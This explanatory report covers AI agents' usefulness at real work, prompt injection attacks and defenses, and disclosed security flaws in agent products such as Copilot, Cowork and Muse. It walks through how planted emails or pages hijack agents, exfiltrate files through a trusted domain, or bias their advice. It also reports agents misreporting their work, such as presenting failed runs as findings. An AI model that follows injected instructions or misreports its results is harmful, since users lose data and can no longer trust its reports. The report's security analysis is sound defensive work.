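Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The agents did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required using judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where a staff designer had made a simple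 one.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed those models too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report would look complete, so only someone who understood the experiment would notice the problem.

Fable 5.1 did meet the standard on one task, making basic charts. It can usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch removed this task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. The 65% average therefore excludes the agent's best task, and in this respect it understates how useful agents are to Epoch.

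Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Epoch is just one small research organization with high standards for writing and graphics, so a company with more routine work might get better results. But Epoch doesn't sell an agent, and it judged the results as an employer would.

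Anthropic's claims for Fable 5.2 are much stronger. The model's product page says it builds financial reports that could take a week, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says it helped engineers complete software migrations that would not have been feasible otherwise. These claims and Epoch's findings can both be true, because a company's announcement describes its best examples, while Epoch's test covers tasks chosen before anyone knew how the model would do.

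Tests on freelance work give some support to both sides. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. In an early round of testing, the best agent could automate only 2.5% of them, according to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and between 18% and 21% for the other leading models in its comparison. That is a very large improvement, but Fable 5.2 still fell short on most of the projects.

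### From tasks to jobs

These tests all measure the quality of an agent's work, not productivity. Measuring productivity would require comparing people who work with agents to similar people who don't, and counting the time spent on requests to the agent and corrections of its work. A higher benchmark score can't show that a company produces more or needs fewer staff.

Jobs also contain much that the tests leave out. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He points out that this excludes dealing with other people and the physical world, and that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. In *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, an earlier post on his newsletter One Useful Thing, he gives the example of his own job as a professor, which includes teaching, doing research,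 supporting students and writing annual reports. An agent that takes over one of these tasks changes how he spends his time without replacing him.

The tests do give some indication of which steps people can hand over, and the answer varies by profession.

**Law.** An agent can read the client's file, find the relevant documents and write a first draft in the required format. The lawyer still has to decide what to ask for and find the three or four points that the draft misses in a typical assignment. Some may be trivial, but the lawyer can't know that without finding them. The lawyer is also still answerable to the client.

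The Legal Agent Benchmark is modeled on work that partners give to associates, so the steps an agent does best are ones that junior lawyers do now. If firms give first drafts to agents, juniors may spend more time checking them. This could weaken their training, because lawyers learn to recognize a missing clause partly by drafting documents themselves. The benchmark can't show whether firms are hiring fewer associates or teaching them differently.

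**Accounting and finance.** Agents can collect receipts, extract figures from long documents and fill in claims. Their accuracy in finding and combining figures has improved slowly. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the OfficeQA score rose only from 77.6% to 78.1%, while the AutomationBench score rose from 17% to 26%. Because about one answer in five is wrong, an accountant has to trace important figures back to their source. The accountant also has to settle questions that can't be answered from the documents, such as which of two conflicting records is correct.

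Routine updates are the easiest administrative work to hand over to an agent, provided that someone has written clear instructions. An administrator who used to reschedule meetings by hand might instead maintain the agent's rules for which meetings take priority. The administrator would also need to check the agent's work, since it may report answering twelve emails when it answered nine.

Agents that act without a request could change this work further. The early tester whose Dot prepared a forgotten invoice did not have to remember the task, which saved him money he would otherwise have lost. Instead of writing the invoice, he had to check that the work was unbilled and that the amount was right.

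**Programming** is a poor guide to these professions because a programmer can run automated tests on an agent's code before reading it, and there are no such tests for a contract or a slide deck. Even code that works can create extra work for its reviewer. On FrontierCode, a benchmark based on real changes to open-source software, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. At higher effort, it sometimes added small changes that nobody had requested, and the graders counted these as failures even when they were correct.

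## Why can text in a file or web page turn an agent against its user?

A language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence enforces which parts the model may follow as instructions. Anyone who can add text to what an agent reads, for example by sending an email, can therefore try to direct it. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no password or access to the user's computer.

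Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, when researchers mostly worried about people typing hostile text into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form, in which the text is in a web page, document or email that a model retrieves. They tested it on Bing's chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that text on the page could steer the chatbot even when the text was invisible to the user. They listed possible harms including stolen data, fraud, break-ins to connected systems, messages that spread themselves between mailboxes, and false summaries. Agents now have much more access than that chatbot had, but they have the same weakness.

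### One stream of text

In the expense-report example, the role labels on the employee's request and the hotel's email indicate which should carry more weight, but they are only more text in the same sequence. They make some of the model's outputs more likely than others, but they can't block anything the way an operating system can stop a program from opening a file without permission, whatever the file contains. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels, along with written warnings to the model, as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

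A useful agent follows some instructions that its user didn't write, and users rarely specify which ones. To file a valid expense claim, for example, the agent has to follow the company's expense guidelines, and the hotel's email may explain how to download the bill. Makers therefore can't solve this problem by training a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's message.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models internally distinguish one source of text from another. They put identical passages of ordinary web text under each role label, such as user or tool, and trained a simple classifier to recognize the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then labeled messages that real users had written to chatbots as tool output. Despite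 the label, the classifier identified these messages mainly as user text in four models, with average scores of 76–88%, because they sounded like something a user would write.

This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted request registered least as user text to 70% when it registered most. The four models tested were mid-sized, and the largest commercial models may distinguish better between sources.

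### The resignation letter

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example of such an attack. OpenAI had trained an AI system to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, to find weaknesses before criminals did. The system put a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

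Nobody had to break into anything:

1. The mail service accepted the malicious message, as it accepts mail from almost anyone.
2. The user let the agent work in the mailbox, which was reasonable for a task about email.
3. The agent opened the message in the course of that task, so the attacker's text entered the context alongside the user's request.
4. The model gave the attacker's text the authority of the user.
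5. The mail service sent the resignation because it came from the user's own signed-in account. For the same reason, a real chief executive would probably have believed it.

Only the fourth step was a mistake, and the mail service had no way to detect it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorized. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges.

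OpenAI responded by training a new version of the agent against such attacks, strengthening the safeguards around it, and releasing the update to all Atlas users.

### When an injection can steal data

A planted instruction can do only what the agent's access allows. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content (anything that someone other than the user could have written), and it can send information out. An attacker can't steal data this way if the agent has no private data or reads only its user's own words.

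The ability to send information out is the hardest of the three to recognize. Email is an obvious route, but any request to a website can carry information to whoever runs the site. An agent with read-only access to someone's mail may still be able to leak those messages if it can also browse the web.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's idea into a design rule. According to the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

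- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the maker needs some other reliable check. The main difference from Willison's conditions is that C covers changes as well as communication.

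Two ordinary tasks show why this matters. For the expense report, an agent searches the mailbox and emails the result to the accounts department. Another agent tidies the Downloads folder on a laptop and deletes duplicates, but has no access to email or the internet.

| | Expense report | Tidying the Downloads folder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Emails from hotels, taxi firms and anyone else | Files from websites and other people |
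| Private data | The whole mailbox | Bank statements, contracts and payslips |
| Way to send data out | Email | None |
| Changes it can make | Sends messages, saves files | Renames, moves and deletes files |
| Willison's conditions | All three, so an attacker could steal data | Two, so an attacker could not |
| Rule of Two | A, B and C, so it needs supervision | A, B and C, so it needs supervision |

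Willison's conditions correctly rule out theft from the Downloads folder, but a hostile file could still lead the agent to delete the contracts. The Rule of Two covers this case because deletion changes the user's files. Anthropic's office agent provides the kind of supervision the rule requires when it asks before permanently deleting a file.

Meta considers an email assistant much like the one in the expense example and offers three ways to make it safer. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but the employee would then have to list every hotel and taxi firm in advance. It could work without private data, perhaps by using a separate mailbox that contains only receipts. Or it could send mail only when the recipient is trusted or the user has checked the draft. The last option suits the expense report best, because the report should go to only one place.

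The Rule of Two also misses some dangerous cases. Suppose the folder contains only published brochures and nothing private. The agent has A and C but not B, so the rule lets it work alone, although a hostile file could still lead it to delete the only copies. Willison welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but later added a similar objection, that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without sensitive data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other precautions, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires.

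Bad advice is even harder to catch. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a seller who controls only the text attached to its own product and knows nothing about the customer. The seller used this text to tell the agent to favor the product, connect it to whatever the agent knew about the customer's needs, and offer help with the next steps. The product's specifications stayed accurate. GPT-5 played the agent, and six AI models played the customers. The share of cases in which the customer chose the seller's product rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three test environments.

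Real people may be harder or easier to influence than these simulated customers. Still, an approval request would not have prevented the harm, because the customer already made the final choice in every case and based it on advice the seller had shaped. This is a particular concern with agents that make unprompted suggestions, such as Muse and Dots.

### Why the database repair doesn't carry over

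None of the main parties to the debate over prompt injection claims to have solved it. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Meta calls it a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all large language models. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security group OWASP, still described it as an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The parties disagree about why it persists and how much it can be reduced.

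Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving databases commands. A carelessly built website inserts whatever a visitor types into such a command, so the database may carry out instructions typed into a search box. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterized query. The website sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database never treats that text as a command.

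Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. David C, a technical director at the centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article, that a database handles instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. He calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises organizations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says a task may not suit a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that natural language lacks the formal grammar that lets software separate code from data in SQL.

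The comparison explains why the old repair fails, but it doesn't prove that no other repair can work. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, attempted a proof. Part of it concerns how well anyone could tell from a model's internal activity whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible method makes errors at a rate of

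½ × (1 − *d*)

*d* measures how far apart the two kinds of text are inside the model. It is 0 if they produce the same patterns equally often and 1 if their patterns never overlap. At *d* = 0.98, the best method would be wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues also argue that the same message can be encoded in endless ways, so no finite amount of training can guarantee that a model will handle them all alike.

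Much depends on whether the patterns overlap. The patterns for single words must overlap, because a model starts with the same numbers for "send" whether the user or a stranger wrote it. But as the model processes a passage, it combines each word with its surroundings, including the role label, and it could in principle learn to keep the patterns for different sources completely separate. Pant and colleagues assume that it doesn't. Measurements by Ye and colleagues support this assumption for the models they tested, but future models could be different.

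The theorem rules out only a perfect guarantee, so it allows for systems in which attacks very rarely succeed. It also doesn't apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that let a program outside the model decide which actions to allow.

### How far training can go

Anthropic is more hopeful about training. Its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, describes a method that plants hostile instructions in simulated web pages and rewards the model for refusing to follow them. Separate programs called classifiers also scan what the model reads for signs of an attack. Anthropic aims for agents that can do high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk". It had reduced the share of attacks that succeeded in its own browser test to about 1%, which it said was still a meaningful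 risk.

Willison doubts that such improvements can ever be enough. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), he argues that 99% is a failing grade in security, because a motivated attacker will keep looking for a way through. If a defense stopped 99% of attempts and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. Makers can block an attack once they notice it, but attackers also learn from their failures, and researchers who adapted their attacks this way defeated 12 published defenses.

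A model trained to resist these attacks may learn to recognize where text came from, which would also protect it against new attacks, or it may only memorize what known attacks look like. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defenses rely on memorization. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

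*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared an open model from Meta with a version trained to resist injections. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, but the ordinary model also sent a reply in about half the cases, and the trained one did so in more than 85%. The emails contained none of the typical phrases of an attack, so training against such phrases may have been of little use. The comparison covered only one model, which is well behind today's best, so it doesn't show that such training usually backfires. But a model can get better at refusing familiar attacks without getting better at judging what its user has authorized.

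### The comparison with scams

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which manipulate people into giving away money or information. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a 2025 attack that read like a routine email about a staff restructuring and worked in half of the tests. A filter that looks for suspicious commands will usually miss a message like this, because recognizing it is as hard as recognizing a lie.

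Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain why this difficulty would remain even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly. Suppose someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and writes that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval is a statement of fact, not an instruction. The agent should pay if the claim is true and refuse if it is false. If the agent can't check, the two cases look identical, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It then wrongly pays on a false claim with probability *p* and wrongly refuses a true one with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error increases the other.

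This argument is about missing information, so greater intelligence alone would not solve the problem. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, which is plausible when a false story contains some clue that it is false. When a claim contains no such clue, the agent needs other evidence, such as the company's approval records or an answer from the department head. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such checks can resolve many cases, and that their proof doesn't establish how often an agent will face a claim it can't check.

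The comparison with scams is weaker in other respects. A clerk may believe a lie in an email but is unlikely to mistake the email for an order from their manager just because it sounds like one. Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that models do make this kind of mistake. Better engineering might correct it, even if lies remain hard to detect. Accountability also differs. OpenAI wants users to be able to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison replies that he would let a friend use his signed-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust.

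Where the comparison holds, it suggests attackers will keep adapting. Criminals are already developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

### Containing an attack that succeeds

Companies limit the harm a deceived employee can do, rather than relying on employees to detect every lie. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so a separate system limits how much the worker can refund.

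*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, applies the same reasoning to agents. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules in software outside it, much as an operating system restricts the programs it runs. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Rules enforced outside the model can still hold after it follows a malicious instruction. If the software lets an agent that handles expense reports send files only to the accounts department, a hostile email can't make the agent send salary letters to a stranger.

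This is the strongest answer to those who consider the problem hopeless, but it depends on someone writing the right rules. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent receives a new task in ordinary language each time, and the task can change along the way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats turning such requests into exact rules as an open research problem. Even a good rule prevents only the harm it describes. The rule about the accounts department would not stop a forged hotel bill from adding €200 to the claim, because the report would still go to the right address.

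## What security flaws have been found in released agent products?

Since 2025, researchers have found serious security flaws in AI products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some would have let an outsider take a user's files or private conversations by sending one email or setting up one web page. In the best-documented cases, nobody has confirmed that a criminal stole anything from a real user.

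The flaws have different causes, which affect how well a maker can repair them. In some cases the model followed instructions from a prompt injection, and in others an ordinary software bug let an attacker take over an agent that already had access to someone's accounts. Other findings concern behavior the maker intended.

### Following a stranger's instructions

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and made it public that June.

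An attacker needed only an employee's email address. The attacker would email the employee a message containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the message together with confidential documents, follow the instructions and send the attacker information from those documents. Anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee was at risk, including emails, stored files and Teams chats.

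Copilot's access controls worked as Microsoft had designed them, since Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. Aim Labs called the problem a "scope violation" because text from outside the company led the model to use data that the text's sender had no right to see. Displaying Copilot's answer could be enough to send the data to an outside server, without Copilot sending an email or taking any other obvious action.

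Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything, and said no customers had been affected. Microsoft runs the service, so it is in a good position to know, but it also has an interest in reassuring customers.

ChatGPT had similar problems. *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes seven flaws and attack techniques, including new forms of indirect prompt injection. An attacker could have used them to secretly take private information from a user's chat history and from the facts ChatGPT remembers between conversations. Tenable found the problems were still present with GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model.

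### Flaw, or intended behavior?

In January 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could steal files through it. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, the attack required two ordinary actions from the user, connecting a folder that contained confidential files and asking Cowork to analyze a document that contained the attacker's hidden instructions. The agent could then send a confidential file to the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude about its contents.

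The attack began with the same mistake by the model as EchoLeak, but it also depended on Anthropic's decision to treat its own service as trusted. Cowork ran its code in a sandbox that blocked connections to almost all outside websites but allowed connections to that service. Anyone can open an Anthropic account, so an attacker could use the service to receive a file.

Anthropic had known about this weakness for months. Researchers found it in October 2025 in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it. Cowork had the same weakness because it was built on the same foundations.

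Anthropic responded mostly by advising users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive local files, to allow internet access only to trusted sites, and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. It also said that the whole industry was still developing agent safety. Cowork was then a research preview, open only to Mac users on the expensive Max plan, so Anthropic could reasonably expect some of them to accept more risk than ordinary office workers would.

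PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to have Cowork organize their desktops, where many people keep sensitive files. It added that a product for non-technical users shouldn't rely on them to recognize an attack. The second objection is hard to answer because even an attentive user would have little reason to be suspicious when an Anthropic product connects to Anthropic. The advice about sensitive files would work, but people who follow it can't use the agent for much of their office work.

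Meta's Muse has raised similar questions about what counts as a flaw. In September 2026, Peter James asked Muse to archive all the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive, and it did. James (2026) reports in *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem* that the archive was about 6.8 gigabytes and contained Meta's internal documentation, code for connecting to other services, memory files, logs of the agent's work and some files holding keys of a type used to log in to other computers.

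James reported this to Meta because internal and sensitive material could leave the system through an ordinary conversation. He didn't establish whether the keys worked or what they gave access to. One of Muse's messages also included a claim about escaping from its sandbox, but James didn't demonstrate an escape. The finding is evidence that Muse didn't keep its internal files confidential. The files came from the environment Meta had assigned to James's session, so he didn't expose other users' data or show that an outsider could have obtained it.

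A finding in October 2026 did involve real users. Muse let people share a conversation as a web page that anyone with the link could open without logging in. Each link contained a long random identifier that outsiders couldn't guess, but Muse put it in a part of the address that internet services may record when someone opens a page. Researchers at the security firm Claroc found these records in a commercial database.

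Claroc found more than 6,800 addresses and inspected a few hundred of the pages, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). Most were unremarkable, but others contained a small-business owner's loan application, a marketing company's revenue review for its chief executive, a property investor's mortgage amounts and income, and notes for a confidential recruitment call that named a contact at an AI lab and gave the meeting time.

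Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, said people could choose to share particular items from Muse on a page that others with the link could open. Meta still paused the feature while it reviewed the report and considered changing how people could discover the links. Claroc didn't contact the people whose pages it had read, so it couldn't confirm who they had meant to share them with. But the owner of a small business probably didn't want anyone who searched a database to be able to read a loan application.

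The language model made no mistake in this case. People have long exposed documents through shared links, but an agent with access to someone's mail and files can quickly combine information from many private sources into one report. Sharing that report can expose more than sharing any one of its sources.

### Ordinary bugs in software with unusual access

Meta released a Mac version of Muse on September 17, 2026. With the user's permission, it can access local files, messages, notes and the calendar, and it keeps running after the user closes its window. Four days later, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who used to work for NASA and the National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in the Mac version.

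To exploit the flaw in Meta's Muse agent, an attacker needed malware already running on the user's Mac. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that this malware could use an undocumented setting to obtain the token that controls the user's agent, without any special permission from macOS. In Wardle's demonstration, a hijacked Muse session located a linked iPhone in Barcelona and made it start scanning for Bluetooth devices.

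Meta removed the setting within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, said the flaw let someone who already had access to the computer gain more control over it, but didn't let a remote attacker break in. Wardle pointed out that a remote attacker could get that first access by tricking the user into running a command.

Both points are correct. Malware on a laptop can do a lot of damage without Muse, so the flaw was much less serious than one an attacker can exploit with only an email. But Muse made it easy for the malware to get from the laptop to the user's phone, and potentially to the online accounts the user had connected, so the bug exposed far more than it would have in an ordinary dictation app.

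Much less is publicly known about a second Muse flaw. An outside researcher reported it through Meta's bug-bounty program, which pays people for finding security flaws. The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), a Reuters story based on The Information's reporting, says the flaw could have let an attacker into a user's dedicated virtual machine, which holds data such as emails and files. An internal incident report showed that Meta initially rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five severity levels. Meta typically uses that rating for incidents with significant impact.

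Meta reportedly responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. The company didn't immediately reply to Reuters. It's unclear from the story what an attacker would have needed, whether Meta had fixed the flaw, or whether the cause was a software bug or a mistake by the model. A warning may help users decide which accounts to connect, but they can't fix a flaw in a machine that Meta runs.

Researchers at the security firm NebuSec published the most extensive attack on Muse on November 20, 2026. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that once Muse opened a malicious web page, the attacker could change the user's conversations and stored memories or copy them to an outside server. The user would see no approval request.

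NebuSec went further by combining a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with another in Linux, the operating system of the user's cloud machine. This gave the researchers full control of that machine, including the user's saved files and the store of logins for connected accounts. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) explains that Meta had isolated the agent from this store and from Sentinel, a program that checks everything the agent sends out and can ask the user for approval. With full control, the researchers could reach both.

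Meta's security team had designed Muse to "assume the agent may be under attack" and to limit the damage if a stranger misled the agent. According to NebuSec, each control worked as designed, but the attack still succeeded. The controls ran on the same machine as the agent and relied on an operating system that had its own flaw.

The attack shows a weakness in the argument for enforcing security outside the model, since the outside software can have bugs too. But it also partly supports that argument. The researchers didn't get from one user's machine into the server beneath it or other users' machines, so the attack would have exposed one person at a time. Programmers can also completely fix a particular bug in a browser or operating system, which they can't yet do for a model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

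NebuSec says the Muse team fixed every weakness before publication. As of the coverage in late November, Meta hadn't publicly confirmed the repairs or commented on the research.

### What Meta's engineers found before the launch

Meta had been working on a more serious version of this problem in the weeks before it released Muse. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, describes several flaws that Meta's engineers found in that period, including ways to break out of a user's virtual machine and reach the system running it or other users' machines. According to internal documents and an anonymous Meta source, at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases.

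Several of the flaws were in the Linux software that Meta uses to run virtual machines, and at least one was related to a weakness that had become public in July. Many companies rely on this software, but with Muse, Meta was letting members of the public direct agents that ran code on its servers. In an internal post on September 18, three Meta executives called this "a fundamentally different paradigm". They wrote that they had strengthened the service because reports of such escapes had suddenly increased and awareness of the dangers of agents had grown.

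That work began on August 27, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted several weeks, continuing after the public had begun using Muse. Engineers reduced the number of internal systems the agents could reach and limited what the machines hosting them could connect to. Staff brought the problem to Mark Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends.

The anonymous source felt that Meta had pressed the teams to finish without delaying the launch, which led to "half-baked protections being rushed out". The source also said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private, and pointed to the product's built-in protections.

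The executives' post confirms that the flaws existed and that the work was urgent, but not that the repairs were poor. The prediction of a breach comes from one person's account of what colleagues believed. Koebler notes that a late security push isn't necessarily unusual before a big launch. NebuSec's attack stopped at the boundary that these teams had been strengthening. The repairs may have held there, or NebuSec may not have tried to get past it.

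Meta now offers outside researchers $300,000, the highest reward on its bug-bounty website, for a way to break out of a Muse virtual machine and reach Meta's internal systems.

### Demonstrations and confirmed thefts

These cases amount to nine findings, counting Tenable's seven flaws and techniques as one and the escapes Meta found before the launch as another. None involved a confirmed theft from real users. Claroc's finding is the only one in which outsiders are known to have read real users' material, and they were the researchers.

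| Finding | Whose data the finders reached | What is known about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Test data | Microsoft said that no customers were affected |
| Tenable's ChatGPT flaws | Test data | No confirmed theft |
| File theft through Cowork | Test data | No confirmed theft |
| Muse's export of its own files | James's own session | No attacker involved |
| Muse's shared conversations | Real users' pages | Claroc found no evidence of misuse, but couldn't tell whether others had found the links |
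| Muse's Mac app | Data in a demonstration | No confirmed theft |
| Access to a Muse user's virtual machine | Not public | No confirmed theft |
| Muse hijacked through a web page | Data in a laboratory test | No confirmed theft |
| Escapes from Muse's virtual machines | Not public | No confirmed theft |

The count covers flaws in the products themselves and leaves out malicious plug-ins, which reach an agent because someone installs them. Six of the nine findings concern Muse, but this doesn't show that Muse is less secure than its competitors. Muse became popular very quickly, and Meta pays researchers to look for flaws in it. A product with fewer published flaws may have had fewer people examining it.

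A count of zero is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. In the case of NebuSec's test, KIberblick reports that, according to the firm, no real users were affected. But The Hacker News points out that NebuSec's write-up doesn't address whether anyone accessed user data before Meta fixed the flaws. Both accounts can be accurate, because NebuSec can vouch for its own experiment but not for what others may have done with the same flaws. Meta is better placed to investigate that but hadn't commented.

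Victims may not notice such a theft. EchoLeak didn't require the employee to open the attacker's email, and the user saw no approval request during the attack on Muse. If someone misused a stolen document, its owner would have little reason to suspect the agent, since the document might have leaked from a mailbox or a colleague's laptop.

Employers may have even less information. Muse gives each user a record of what it has done and plans to do, but Columbus found no equivalent for a company's security staff, such as an administrator's console or a way to export the records to the company's monitoring systems. If an employee connects a work mailbox to Muse and an attacker takes messages through it, the employer may have to reconstruct what happened from the mail service's logs.

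There are also reasons to think such thefts have been rare so far. Makers often fixed flaws before or soon after researchers published them, which left criminals little time to copy a published attack. General-purpose agents are also new, and criminals already have cheaper methods that work on many more people, such as fake login pages. These reasons may not last, because millions of people have now connected their accounts to agents and criminals are developing tools to exploit them.

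## What risks do connectors, plug-ins and memory add?

Some of an agent's risks arise only after installation, when the user connects more accounts, adds plug-ins and lets the agent remember things between tasks. Each of these can bring in text or code from strangers. A maker can test its own product before release, but not every combination that users will put together.

### The common standard for connectors

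Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. It has become the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. In MCP, a program called a server connects the agent to a service such as a calendar or an accounting system. The server gives the agent a list of tools with a written description of each, and runs a tool when the agent calls it. A company that builds one server can therefore connect its service to every agent product that supports MCP.

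Claude's directory lists more than 950 of these servers, and millions of people use them every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). When the Model Context Protocol project released the current version in July, it announced that developers download the main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP's security rules are mostly about access tokens. The current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires servers to reject any token meant for another service, because an attacker who broke into one service could otherwise use its tokens to get into others. The July version also requires agent products to confirm which sign-in server they are dealing with before they exchange a login code for a token. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), let developers decide whether to use authorization.

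A valid token doesn't show that the user wanted the action, or that a tool does what its description claims. Under the MCP standard, makers should get the user's consent before an agent uses any tool, but according to its documentation, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

Read-only labels, which help agent products determine when to ask for approval, don't guarantee safety either. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Products are supposed to distrust labels from untrusted servers, but most trust whatever the user has installed. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted further labels for trust and sensitivity, and several large companies have joined a group to work on them.

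Even accurate labels on individual tools would miss part of the risk, because users often combine tools from several servers and the danger depends on everything the agent can use in a session. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), an industry paper, sorts the risks of MCP into twelve categories with almost forty threats, and notes that data leaks have already occurred.

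### Tokens that allow too much for too long

For the expense report, the agent needs to read three emails and send one, but its token usually covers all of the employee's mail. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains one reason for such broad access. A general-purpose agent product can't determine in advance which permissions its user's tasks will need. If a server doesn't specify which ones are needed, the product requests every permission the server lists.

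The guide recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions and requesting more when the agent first attempts something that requires them. This interrupts the user more often, but it limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. It also makes access easier to withdraw, because revoking one broad token stops everything that depends on it, including work the user wants to continue, which gives people a reason to leave it in place.

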